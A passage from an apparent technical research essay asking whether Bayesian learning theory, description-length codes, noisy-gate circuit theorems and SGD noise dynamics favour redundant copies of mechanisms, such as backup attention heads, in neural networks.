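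This machine is highly degenerate but contains no spare copies. Most of the 24 misreadings are harmless because they affect instructions that resemble idle units. Either the machine doesn't use the instruction in those two steps, or the instruction's effect comes too late to matter. For example, the machine never leaves the accept state in normal operation, so what it writes after finding an A is irrelevant.

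The result also depends on the choice of universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one that recognises part of a program and looks up its output instead of running it. Misreadings inside the skipped part would have no effect, and error correction there would not affect λ. Changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable guarantee for this geometry.

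### Three copies against one copy and unused space

A small example can test whether copying lowers λ. Suppose a program has ten instructions, each with one possible misreading, and the machine reads each once per run. Any misreading spoils the output. The probability of a wrong answer is then about S, the sum of the ten misreading probabilities, and the loss is proportional to S². The loss stays below ε when S is below about √ε, which in ten dimensions gives a volume proportional to ε^5, so λ = 5. The machine never reads any extra symbols the tape has room for, so they add nothing to λ.

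Now fill that room with two more copies, and let a protected majority vote choose the answer. The vote fails when two copies fail, which has probability of about

S₁S₂ + S₁S₃ + S₂S₃

where each S is the sum for one copy. The loss is proportional to the square of this expression. If the three sums are similar in size, each can be as large as about ε^(1/4). With 30 dimensions, the volume is proportional to ε^(30/4), which gives λ = 7.5. An unequal split doesn't help. If one copy may fail freely, the other two must both stay below √ε, and the volume shrinks to ε^10.

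One copy beside unused space therefore has the lower λ. Ignoring constants, the odds in its favour are n^2.5 to 1, which is 10^15 to 1 at n = 1,000,000 examples. Murfet and Troiani caution that lower-order terms may matter a good deal for inferring programs, so this figure shows which arrangement is favoured but is not a realistic estimate of the odds.

More copies make things worse. A vote among 2r + 1 copies corrects r failures, and the same calculation gives λ = 5(2r + 1)/(r + 1), which is 7.5 for three copies, 8.3 for five, and approaches 10 as the number of copies grows. λ rises because the number of misreading probabilities grows faster than the protection, even though each misreading matters less.

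An error-correcting code does better with far fewer extra symbols. The ten instructions can be written as ten binary symbols, with four check symbols added, each recording whether a certain subset of the instructions contains an odd number of 1s. The four checks can pass or fail in 16 combinations, and the decoder needs only 15, one for each of the 14 symbols it might misread and one for no error. If a protected decoder reads the 14 symbols, repairs any single misreading and then runs the program, d = 14 and C = 1, so λ is at most 14/4 = 3.5.

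The machine could instead run the same ten instructions three times and take a protected vote. Because each run draws new misreadings, the vote corrects any single one without adding symbols, and λ = 10/4 = 2.5. Alternatively, a second copy could take over when a perfect, protected detector finds that the first has failed. The output is then wrong only if both copies fail, so the loss is proportional to (S₁S₂)² and λ = 5, the same as for one copy.

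| Arrangement | Possible misreadings | λ |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, other space unused | 10 | 5 |
| Three copies, protected vote | 30 | 7.5 |
| One copy and a standby, protected detector | 20 | 5 |
| 14-symbol code, protected decoder | 14 | at most 3.5 |
| One copy run three times, protected vote | 10 | 2.5 |

The standby is the arrangement most like a backup head. It has a slight advantage over the single copy because its multiplicity m is 2, which multiplies its posterior mass by about log n. But this advantage depends on a detector that never fails and adds no penalty.

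The ranking would change if the correction mechanism were unprotected. Each decoder instruction that can spoil the output adds 1/2 to λ, so three such instructions would cancel the benefit of the 14-symbol code. Larger programs can support larger decoders. A program with 1,000 binary instructions needs only ten check symbols, which lower its bound from 500 to 1,010/4 = 252.5. The decoder could have up to 494 vulnerable instructions and still keep the total below 500.

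The computer scientist Savage and a co-author point out that efficient codes have protected data transmission very successfully, but that protecting a computation by running it on encoded data has proved more difficult. The 14-symbol example avoids this difficulty by decoding the instructions first and then assuming that the machine runs them without further errors.

### Circuits whose gates fail

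An older theory covers how many extra components a computation needs when its parts are unreliable. It began with John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). In the standard version, each gate independently outputs the wrong bit with a fixed probability. Unlike Murfet's misreading probabilities, this probability does not shrink as evidence accumulates. A large circuit therefore needs some error correction, whereas in Murfet's setting error correction only increases the posterior mass.

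The problem grows with the size of the circuit. As Pippenger (1986) explains in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, a circuit with L gates that each fail with probability p fails with probability at most Lp. With p = 0.001 and 1,000 gates, that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Von Neumann's solution was to compute each intermediate result several times and take a majority vote, which works if p is small enough.

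Pippenger works through a case in which every gate takes three inputs, outputs the opposite of their majority and works correctly with probability 0.984. If each input to a step of the computation is correct with probability 0.956, the step's result is correct with probability about 0.90. A correcting step then feeds three separately computed copies of that result into one gate, which raises the probability back to 0.956. Alternating the two kinds of step stops errors from accumulating and roughly doubles the depth.

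This scheme uses little extra time but many extra gates, because every correcting step needs three copies of everything before it. A prior that penalizes parallel running time would therefore penalize the scheme only slightly, especially when gates are reliable. If each gate fails one time in a million, Pippenger's limiting formula implies only about 10% more depth.

Other constructions need far fewer gates. Von Neumann argued informally that a function whose smallest circuit has L gates can be computed with at most a constant times L log L unreliable gates, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved this bound. They also argued that some functions need the logarithmic factor. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, found errors in that proof and gave a new one for parity, the function that is 1 when an odd number of its n input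 bits are 1.

Their proof treats part of each gate's noise as noise on its input wires. Suppose the circuit receives each of its n input bits over m wires, and each wire flips the bit with probability q. With probability q^m, all m wires are wrong, and even the best circuit gets that bit wrong. One wrong bit reverses the parity, so the error probabilities for the n bits must add up to less than a small constant, and m must grow in proportion to log n. With a million inputs, q = 0.01 and at most a 10% chance of a wrong answer, the circuit needs an average of about 3.5 wires per input.

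Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, proved more generally that reliably computing a function with sensitivity s takes at least on the order of s log s noisy gates. A function has sensitivity s if, for some input, flipping any one of s different bits changes the output. *Lower Bounds for Noisy Boolean Decision Trees* applies this bound to two of the simplest functions, the AND and the OR of n inputs. Both have sensitivity n, so they need at least on the order of n log n noisy gates, compared with n − 1 perfect two-input gates.

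The logarithmic factor does not apply to every function. In *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985), Pippenger showed that for "almost all" Boolean functions, unreliable gates increase the size by at most a constant factor. But a typical Boolean function is very complex. With 30 inputs, it needs about 2^30/30 (36 million) gates, up to a constant factor. Its sensitivity is at most 30, so the s log s bound is far smaller than the size it needs even with reliable gates. Functions simple enough for a network to learn may be the ones for which the logarithmic factor matters.

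A circuit that must tolerate any k faults also needs more gates as k grows. *On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates* proves a lower bound on the order of k log k / log log k gates for any function that depends on all its inputs in a suitable sense. This worst-case setting is closer to the condition in *Programs as Singularities*, which requires correction of every error pattern up to a given size. If programs without protected parts obeyed a similar law, d would eventually grow faster than C, so beyond some amount of error correction, adding more would raise the bound d/(2(C + 1)).

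### How far a reliable-circuit prior could depart from a minimal one

These theorems limit how much a preference for reliable circuits could differ from a preference for small ones. A reliable-circuit prior would score each function by the size of the smallest circuit that computes it reliably with gates that fail at a fixed rate. A minimal-circuit prior uses the size of the smallest circuit of perfect gates. For a function that needs L perfect gates, the reliable-circuit score is at least L and at most a constant times L log L.

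The two priors therefore rank functions in broadly the same order. If one function needs 1,000 perfect gates and another needs 1,000,000, the first function's reliable circuit has at most about 10,000 gates, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant, so it still ranks far higher. The order can reverse only if the sizes differ by less than roughly the logarithmic factor. For example, parity could rank below a function whose minimal circuit is slightly larger but grows by only a constant factor when made reliable.

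The probabilities can differ much more than the ranks. If each gate halves a circuit's weight, going from 1,000 to 10,000 gates reduces the weight from 2^−1,000 to 2^−10,000. A learner with the reliable-circuit prior would need far more evidence before accepting a function that is hard to protect.

The priors differ most over mechanisms. Among implementations of the same function, the minimal-circuit prior gives the most weight to one with no spare parts, while a prior that requires reliability excludes that implementation if it fails too often. Two learners that treat the same functions as simple could therefore still build very different networks. Finding duplicated mechanisms could count against a minimal-circuit prior over implementations without showing that training favors complicated functions.

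The noisy-gate theorems also don't conflict with the finding that three copies raise λ. A reliable-circuit prior assumes a fixed failure rate and favors circuits that can tolerate it, whereas the learner in Murfet's model can keep a single copy and infer that its misreading probabilities are very small. With n = 1,000,000 examples, the total misreading probability for the ten-instruction program is about n^(−1/2) = 0.001. Running the same instructions three times and taking a vote lets that probability rise to about n^(−1/4) = 0.03. Correction alone would increase the volume of acceptable programs, but the separate copies add so many dimensions that the volume shrinks overall.

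### What remains unproved for neural networks

Murfet wrote in *Simple versus Short* that nobody knows whether neural network training prefers run-time error correction, and named backup heads as a good candidate. Murfet and Troiani's wider hypothesis, which they call structural Bayesianism, is that the posterior can distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function, perhaps in neural networks as well as Turing machines.

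One gap is that Watanabe's free energy formula applies to Bayesian learning, and no counterpart is known for gradient descent from random starting weights. Murfet noted that the relation between Bayesian learning and network training is not understood, and chose the Bayesian case partly because theorems about it are easier to prove.

The noise in Murfet's machine also differs from the noise in a neural network. The machine draws a new error each time it reads an instruction, which is why running one copy three times helps so much. A shifted weight in a neural network stays shifted throughout the computation. If a transformer uses the same weights at several positions or steps, the shift affects all of them, and a vote among the results may repeat the error. Separate heads can have independent shifts, but they also have separate weights, as in the arrangement with three copies.

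A commenter on *Simple versus Short* pointed to superposition as another possible source of run-time noise in networks. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with each other. The commenter suggested that training selects many short programs that run in parallel and constantly clean up this interference. If so, error correction would lower the loss in normal operation, and even a minimal-circuit prior could allow the extra parts because they improve the fit.

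To lower λ, backup heads would also need to correct errors more completely than the known examples do, so that a small fault no longer affects the output at first order. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the backups cut the first-order effect of weakening the name movers to about a third but don't remove it. This makes the low-loss region about three times as wide in that direction but leaves the direction's contribution to λ unchanged.

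Widening one direction threefold lowers the free energy by log 3, or about 1.1, regardless of the number of examples, n. Each extra weight that must stay near a particular value raises it by about ½ log n, which is 6.9 at n = 1,000,000. The backups would therefore have to widen at least seven independent directions threefold to offset one such weight. But if the backup heads already do useful work on other text, that work already constrains their weights, and protecting the name movers may add little or nothing to the free energy.

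## Whether a preference for large volumes is a preference for short descriptions

Robustness and simplicity might be the same property measured in different ways. A solution that tolerates errors in its weights fills more of weight space, and a larger region takes fewer bits to specify. A learner that prefers large volumes would then already prefer short descriptions, so redundant copies of a circuit that enlarge the volume would not be evidence against simplicity. This argument is correct for a code built from the network's own weight space, but it is much less clear that description lengths in that code agree with program length or circuit size.

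### Measuring volume in bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a long list of weight settings drawn at random from the prior. The sender wants to point to any setting that does a certain job well enough, and such settings fill a fraction V of weight space. The first one appears around position 1/V on the list, and stating that position takes about

−log₂ V

bits. A solution that fills a thousandth of the space costs about 10 bits, and one that fills a millionth costs about 20. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat-minimum code states each weight separately, so it measures only the box that fits inside the low-loss region. The volume code also takes in curved valleys, where one weight can change freely as long as another compensates.

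The link between volume and description length goes back at least to 1993, when Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed adding noise to a network's weights and penalising the information they contain. In their scheme, a sender draws the weights at random from a distribution Q. After decoding the data, the receiver can work out Q and recover the random bits used in the draw, so those bits are subtracted from the description length of the weights. The net length is the divergence of Q from a shared prior P. If P is uniform over weight space and Q is uniform over a region filling a fraction V of it, the net length is exactly −log₂ V bits.

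In 2026, Zach Furman answered a reader who had asked whether simplicity is really robustness, with different measures of simplicity corresponding to different kinds of disturbance. Furman called this basically correct. On this account, a solution that is robust to changes in its weights is simple because it needs no fine-tuning and many weight settings carry out the same effective computation. Furman measures this robustness by the learning coefficient λ, so a dormant backup, which protects only against the loss of a whole component, need not make a network simpler in this sense.

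### A two-part code for degenerate models

Classical work on minimum description length covers only regular models, which excludes neural networks. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended the theory to degenerate models. They considered messages in two parts, the first naming a probability distribution and the second using it to encode n data points. They proved that some code of this kind exceeds the length achieved with the true distribution by only

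λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where m is the multiplicity. These are the same terms that measure complexity in Watanabe's free energy.

To build the code, the sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions, spaced so that every distribution the network can express lies within ε of a grid point. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra code length per data point from using the wrong distribution. Each grid point gets a codeword whose length is minus the logarithm of the fraction of weight space that produces distributions within ε of it, so distributions that many weight settings produce get short codewords.

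A finer grid makes the first part of the message longer and the second part shorter. By the volume law, naming the grid point takes about λ log(1/ε), and encoding the data with a slightly wrong distribution adds about nε. The total is smallest at ε = λ/n, where naming the grid point takes λ log n plus a constant and the wrong distribution adds λ. A much finer grid would use extra bits to encode differences too small to detect with n data points.

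Because the volume is proportional to ε^λ, λ is also the number of extra bits needed each time the loss tolerance is halved. For the two-unit tanh network with 1,000,000 examples, reaching a tolerance of one in a million takes about 20 halvings, or about 25 bits for the copied unit (λ = 5/4) and 30 for the idle one (λ = 3/2), ignoring constants. The 5-bit gap is the earlier posterior odds of 32 to 1 expressed in bits, and most of it disappears if the idle unit's two weights are both near zero.

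The theorem treats these two arrangements alike, because its code encodes distributions and both networks produce the same one. Its λ is the lowest that any implementation achieves, so the function takes 25 bits however a particular network computes it. The 30-bit figure is the length of a more specific message, which specifies a network with an idle second unit.

The proof also assumes that the data points are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness when the data is language. They suggest treating each full context window of training text as one data point, which makes the assumption more reasonable for pretraining but doesn't cover later fine-tuning.

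### Tests on the Pythia models

If λ measures description length, models with a higher λ should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. They mainly used quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They chose the range of values that gave the lowest loss, then looked for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

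For long stretches of training, the number of levels a model needed rose in a straight line with its estimated λ. The fits had an R² of at least 0.98, meaning that the line accounted for at least 98% of the variation, but they left out some of the checkpoints. Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave less consistent results:

| Method | Relation to estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimise loss | Linear over selected checkpoints |
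| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | More levels needed as λ rises, but poorer linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly less compressible as λ rises, but level late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Mostly less noise tolerated as λ rises |
| Noise of the same size on every weight | No simple pattern |
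| Removing attention heads | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

Urdshals and colleagues suggest that fixed-size noise behaves differently because the weights change in size during training. This is plausible because the amount of noise a network tolerates depends on the scale of its weights, whereas λ does not.

Removing heads is the most relevant test for duplication, but it gave no usable comparison. Even a usable one would have been hard to interpret, because the experimenters removed heads at random and then retrained the model for 1,000 steps. A small rise in loss could mean either that spare heads already existed or that the remaining heads learned to replace the lost ones.

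The linear fits are weaker evidence than their R² suggests, because both quantities tend to rise during training. Any two such quantities will be correlated, whether or not one explains the other. Comparing separately trained models with the same loss but different λ would be more convincing.

The straight line is also not quite what the theory predicts. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that a cell of the rounding grid must fit inside the low-loss region, which gives

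bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

for a model with d weights. The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of levels, so the levels should grow exponentially with λ. Over a narrow range an exponential can look straight, so the fits don't rule the formula out.

A bigger problem is that the estimates of λ are only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues themselves list these values as unrealistic. With λ = 500, d = 6.9 billion and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00000007 bits per weight. Even the largest possible λ, d/2, gives only half a bit per weight. A tolerance of 0.5 is probably too large for a law about vanishingly small tolerances, and the constants the formula omits must account for most of the bits. The experiments support the estimates as a relative measure of complexity within one training run, but they don't confirm the predicted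 code length.

### Bushnaq's bound and the link to programs

Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* connects volume to prediction without assuming that inputs are independent draws from one distribution. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a box of weights and predicts a series of yes-or-no labels, updating by Bayes' rule after each one. For any reference network w* in the box and any tolerance ε, its total expected error over N labels, in bits, satisfies

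learner's error ≤ C + Nε + error of w*

Here C is −log₂ of the fraction of the box whose networks match w*'s log-probabilities to within ε on every possible input.

The learner's prediction averages over all the weights in the box. A fraction 2^(−C) of them give each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it. The average probability of the whole series of N labels is therefore at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) times w*'s probability. Taking −log₂ gives the bound: the learner's total log loss exceeds w*'s by at most C + Nε bits. If C is 1,000 bits at ε = 0.001, the excess over 100,000 labels is at most 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per label.

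C resembles the volume in singular learning theory, but it requires agreement on every input, while λ depends on the average error over the training distribution. A ReLU unit that is off for every training input adds nothing to λ, but it may switch on for another input and add to C. Bushnaq guessed that C would tend to be smaller than the corresponding in-distribution quantity. If w* is exactly right, the reverse must hold at the same ε, because the networks that match it on every input are a subset of those that match it on average.

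The bound can also be loose. Suppose a single weight changes the log-probabilities in proportion to how far it moves. Then C is about log₂(1/ε), the best ε is around 1/N, and the bound on excess error is about log₂ N. The true excess for a regular one-parameter model is about half that, because the average loss rises with the square of a small change in log-probability, while the bound rises linearly with the change.

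Solomonoff's method satisfies a similar bound, with the length of the shortest program in place of C. Bushnaq therefore asked whether learning with a neural network is equivalent to learning with programs that have limited time and memory, and offered two conjectures:

- If a function is cheap to specify in a network's weight space, a program learner can also predict with it cheaply, after a fixed charge for describing the architecture.
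- If a program is short, a network learner can also predict with it cheaply, after a fixed charge for simulating the programs' computer.

Bushnaq thinks something like the first is true, since a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network. The second is probably false in general, because Bushnaq's definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters. Polynomials are one such family, and a uniform prior over their coefficients is unlikely to behave like a prior over programs.

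Bushnaq originally expected the second conjecture to hold for architectures that can imitate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. Proving it was hard because a short program leaves many weights unused, and the proof needs these weights to be harmless whatever their values. Bushnaq's attempts kept producing bounds in which each bit of program length took up more than one bit of weight space. If each bit took up two, a program 10 bits longer could have 2^20 times less volume instead of 2^10.

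Even a proof of the second conjecture would not remove the penalty for parallel copies, because two attention heads working side by side would still need separate weights.

### Why random weights favour simple functions

A uniform prior over weights can be far from uniform over functions. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with bit strings of a fixed length in which only the part before the first "END" marker matters. In strings of 100 bits, a 20-bit description, including the marker, leaves 80 bits free, so 2^80 strings express it. A 60-bit description leaves 40 bits free, so a random string is 2^40 times more likely to express the shorter description. The preference disappears if the prior is uniform over valid descriptions that stop at the marker, since each description then appears once.

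Unused weights play the part of the free bits. Buzaglo and colleagues suppose that a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels and that a wider "student" of the same depth gets random weights, each taking one of Q values including zero. They count the ways in which the student can reproduce the teacher. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, some of the student's units copy the teacher's weights. The remaining units have an outgoing weight of zero, which leaves their incoming weights free. With d₀ inputs, d* teacher units and d student units, the description length of the function is at most

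(d₀ × d* + d) × log₂ Q bits

With 10 inputs, 5 teacher units, 100 student units and 16 possible values per weight (4 bits), the bound is 600 bits. Listing all the student's weights would take 4,400 bits, and listing only the teacher's would take 220.

This length determines how much data the student needs. Suppose someone draws random students until one classifies every training example correctly. With about 4,300 examples, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that this student's error rate on new data is below 10%. A standard bound that counts every weight in the student would require about 30,500. Buzaglo and colleagues cite experiments by Chiang and colleagues in which networks found by this kind of guessing generalised as well as networks trained by SGD. The experiments were small because guessing becomes impractical beyond a few dozen examples.

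The redundancy in this theorem consists of idle units, not duplicated mechanisms. In the same example, an idle unit takes 4 bits to specify, for its zero outgoing weight. A spare that copies a working unit takes 40 bits, because it must match all 10 of that unit's incoming weights, although the two can share the outgoing weight in almost any way. For any given pair, the uniform prior therefore favours an idle spare over a copy by roughly 2^36 to 1. Continuous weights narrow this gap, because near-copies also work, but the tanh results still favour idleness once a unit has three or more incoming weights and one output. In this setting, preferring large volumes is therefore close to preferring few working units, much as a minimal-circuit prior does.

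How many weights must be zero to switch off a surplus unit depends on the architecture. In deeper networks, the unit's connections to every working unit in the next layer must be zero. If each unit also has an adjustable scale factor, as in many normalised networks, setting that factor to zero is enough. For a layer of 1,000 units fed by another 1,000, with a teacher 100 units wide, the bound includes about 100,000 weights without scale factors and 12,000 with them. Buzaglo and colleagues expect a similar result for surplus attention heads if the network has no layer normalisation.

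Nobody knows how narrow a teacher network could be and still produce the labels in real data. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the test error of ResNet-50, an image network, on ImageNet. Their bound would explain that error if a teacher with about 159,000 parameters and a twentieth of ResNet-50's channels per layer could produce the labels. They could not check whether such a teacher exists, since training may fail to find it. The theorem covers random sampling and not SGD, although it implies that an algorithm that generalises poorly must favour an unusually small part of the space of solutions.

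Another group measured the same bias directly by studying the parameter-function map, which takes each weight setting to the function it computes. According to *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024), Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave untrained networks random weights and found that they favoured simple Boolean functions. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved a bias of this kind for a perceptron, a single unit that outputs 0 or 1. Random perceptrons are biased towards functions whose outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1, which have low Boolean complexity because listing the exceptions is enough to describe them. In samples with seven inputs, a network with one hidden layer showed a stronger bias than the perceptron.

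Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, summarises the pattern as an approximate upper limit on the prior probability of a function f with complexity K:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK)

The value of *a* matters a great deal. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so if each has a probability close to the limit of about 2^(−*a*K), their total probability is about 2^((1−*a*)K). At *a* = 1, every level of complexity gets a similar share. At *a* = 0.9, functions of complexity 100 get about 1,000 times the share of the simplest functions. *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor* reports that small departures from the exact exponential bias severely damaged generalisation on simple Boolean functions.

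In tanh networks, larger initial weights produce a "chaotic" regime in which the outputs become very sensitive to the inputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), by Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis, shows that in this regime the bias toward simple functions weakens as depth grows, and that the prior over functions becomes completely uniform in the limit. So having many weights is not enough to produce a preference for simplicity.

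These experiments don't settle which kind of simplicity the prior favours. They mostly estimate a function's complexity by how much a file-compression method shortens its table of outputs. In the 2019 work, that estimate correlated with Boolean complexity, the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, so the two are hard to separate.

Mingard's thesis gives a sharper answer for one special network with discrete weights. The network's prior exponentially favours functions with a short disjunctive normal form, an OR of several ANDs, which is a kind of two-layer circuit. The parity of seven bits is complex by this standard because it needs 64 ANDs, but it is simple by most others, since a chain of six XOR gates computes it and a program for it is only a few lines long.

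### Lengths that depend on the architecture

Joar Skalse, who co-authored the 2019 work on perceptrons, has argued that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. The theory shows that a Bayesian learner does well relative to the prior built into its own model. It doesn't show that this prior suits the real world. Skalse's example is a polynomial whose coefficients are products of different numbers of parameters:

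f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Given one data point, f(1) = 1, the constant function f(x) = 1 seems the simplest answer. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has a lower λ, because setting the other coefficients to zero leaves more parameters free.

The example doesn't quite work as stated. Suppose each candidate in turn is the true function, and the inputs are spread over a range so that errors in different coefficients can't cancel. Each of the five coefficients then adds 1/2 to λ, whether or not it is zero, because a product of parameters near zero has the same exponent as a single parameter. Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2 and differ only in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so the theory favours x⁴ by powers of log n.

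A smaller model correctly illustrates Skalse's point. Let f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂⁵. For the constant function, both parameters affect the loss at second order, so each adds 1/2 to λ and λ = 1. For x⁴, θ₁ still adds 1/2, but the loss rises only as the tenth power of θ₂, which adds 1/10, so λ = 3/5. If the two functions fit equally well, the posterior favors x⁴ by n^(2/5), or about 250 to 1 at n = 1,000,000. By choosing how the parameters enter the formula, a designer can give almost any function a low λ.

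Murfet accepted that such models exist but denied that they count against the theory. He described Kolmogorov complexity as an absolute measure of the information needed to specify a machine from scratch, and λ as a relative measure of the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right within a given model. Murfet also thought that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data.

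By the end they differed mainly in emphasis. Skalse expects low λ to go with simple functions in real neural networks, but regards this as an assumption that the theory doesn't supply. The work on narrow teachers and random Boolean functions is evidence for the assumption. But it concerns which functions a network computes, not how it computes them, so we can't infer the number of copies from even a strong bias towards simple functions.

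The volume code and circuit size can rank implementations differently. In the two-unit tanh network, the copy has the shorter description even though it has twice as many working units. With ReLU units, its description is the longer one. Neither result depends on how many gates the computation needs, because description length under the volume code depends on how precisely the weights must be specified.

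Calling robustness a form of simplicity is therefore only a weak defence of simplicity. Any prior defines a code in which likelier solutions have shorter descriptions, so if training favoured copies, someone could always build a code that makes copies short. Fixing the code before inspecting the trained network makes the claim testable. The volume code meets this condition for a given architecture, because λ can be calculated or estimated for networks with and without a spare mechanism, and the result may favour either.

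## How gradient noise, dropout, weight decay and long training treat copies

The volume code and the learning coefficient λ describe an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from its starting weights. If random noise were equally strong everywhere and in every direction, the weights would eventually settle into a distribution proportional to e^(−loss/T), where T depends on the strength of the noise. This distribution has the same form as a Bayesian posterior. But the noise in SGD comes from differences between the gradients of individual training examples, so it is stronger in some places than others, and the weights tend to drift towards places where it is weak. A region can therefore attract SGD without having a low loss or a large volume.

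### Gradient noise produces idle units and clones

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, start from regions that SGD cannot leave. They call a set of weight settings invariant if SGD stays inside it once it enters, whichever batches it draws. Two kinds appear in almost every network:

- In the first kind, a unit has vanished, meaning that its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. The gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its output, which is zero, and the gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, which are also zero.
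- In the second kind, two units in the same layer have identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. Every example then gives both units the same gradient, so they move together.

A layer of 100 units has 100 invariant sets of the first kind and 4,950 of the second, one for each pair of units. When two units are identical, the second adds to the unit count without adding a new function. Chen and colleagues call the result a simpler subnetwork. That is correct if simplicity means few distinct features, but a prior on circuit size would still count both units.

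SGD can also pull the weights towards these sets from outside. No example pushes the weights off an invariant set, so the noise across it fades to zero as the weights approach. Close to the set, the noise is proportional to the distance θ from it, and each step multiplies θ by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies θ by 0.9, so over many steps θ almost certainly shrinks towards zero, even though the average factor is 1.05.

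In continuous time, if the gradient pushes θ away from the set at rate μ and the noise has strength ζθ, then log θ drifts at rate μ − ζ²/2. The weights collapse onto the set if μ is below ζ²/2. Chen and colleagues write this condition in terms of the loss L and the diffusion D, which is half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time:

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

The first term is the curvature of the loss in directions leading away from the set. It is negative when moving away lowers the loss, but enough noise can outweigh it. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so higher learning rates and smaller batches should both strengthen the attraction to the set. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) recovers the same threshold.

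A loss of ¼(θ² − μ)² shows how far this can depart from a Bayesian result. It has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. With noise of strength ζθ, the long-run probability density is proportional to

|θ|^(2μ/ζ² − 2) × e^(−θ²/ζ²)

For μ = 1 and ζ = 0.5, the density peaks at ±0.87, near the minima of the loss. Once ζ reaches √2, the density is so concentrated around zero that θ collapses to zero. A posterior based on the same loss would have a local minimum in density at zero.

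Chen and colleagues proved that a single unit trained with noisy labels vanishes if the noise is strong enough relative to the signal, which is the slope of the best straight-line fit to the data. For a tanh unit with a learning rate of 0.1 and label noise of variance 1, this happens if the slope is below 0.05. They have no matching theorem for identical units, but in a two-unit simulation, noise made the units merge. Merging was faster at higher learning rates, up to a threshold above which the units did not merge.

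They also looked for both effects in the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After long training, several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming weights, and the neurons in each cluster also had nearly identical outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons (those that had neither vanished nor merged). In VGG-16, the independent fraction dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, so noise seems to have removed some of the spare capacity.

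Batch size fits the theory less well. Smaller batches should act like higher learning rates, but the number of independent neurons didn't change in a simple way with batch size. The theorems also concern a continuous approximation to SGD. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) proves that gradient descent can stably optimise a loss with interchangeable neurons only while it preserves the neurons' topology. This implies that distinct neurons can come very close together during stable training but can't become identical.

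Gradient noise can therefore produce clones even if training does not favor robustness. But these clones are all active. If two equal clones contribute to the same output, deleting one removes half of their combined contribution, and nothing in this mechanism makes the other compensate as a backup head does.

### Label noise and large steps favour low curvature

Noise can also make copies by pushing training towards flatter minima. Suppose a network fits its data with squared error, and every label carries fresh noise of variance σ² at each step. In a direction with curvature h, the gradient noise has variance σ²h/β, where β is the batch size, while the gradient pulls the weights back in proportion to h. The two effects of h cancel. With a small learning rate η, the weights jitter with a variance of about ησ²/(2β) in every curved direction, which raises the average loss by half that variance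 times the Hessian trace. Training then behaves roughly as if the loss had an extra term:

(ησ²/4β) × trace

Chen and colleagues cite rigorous versions of this result by Blanc and colleagues and by Damian and colleagues. In the parallel-path linear network, where the trace is L × k^(2/L − 1), label noise neither favours nor penalises copies at depth 2, but at depth 3 or more it favours dividing the work evenly among as many paths as possible.

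Large learning rates also limit curvature, even without noise. In a valley with curvature h, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the weights' displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so if h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the largest curvature usually rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which they named the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that curvature rises like this only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate leaves room for it to grow.

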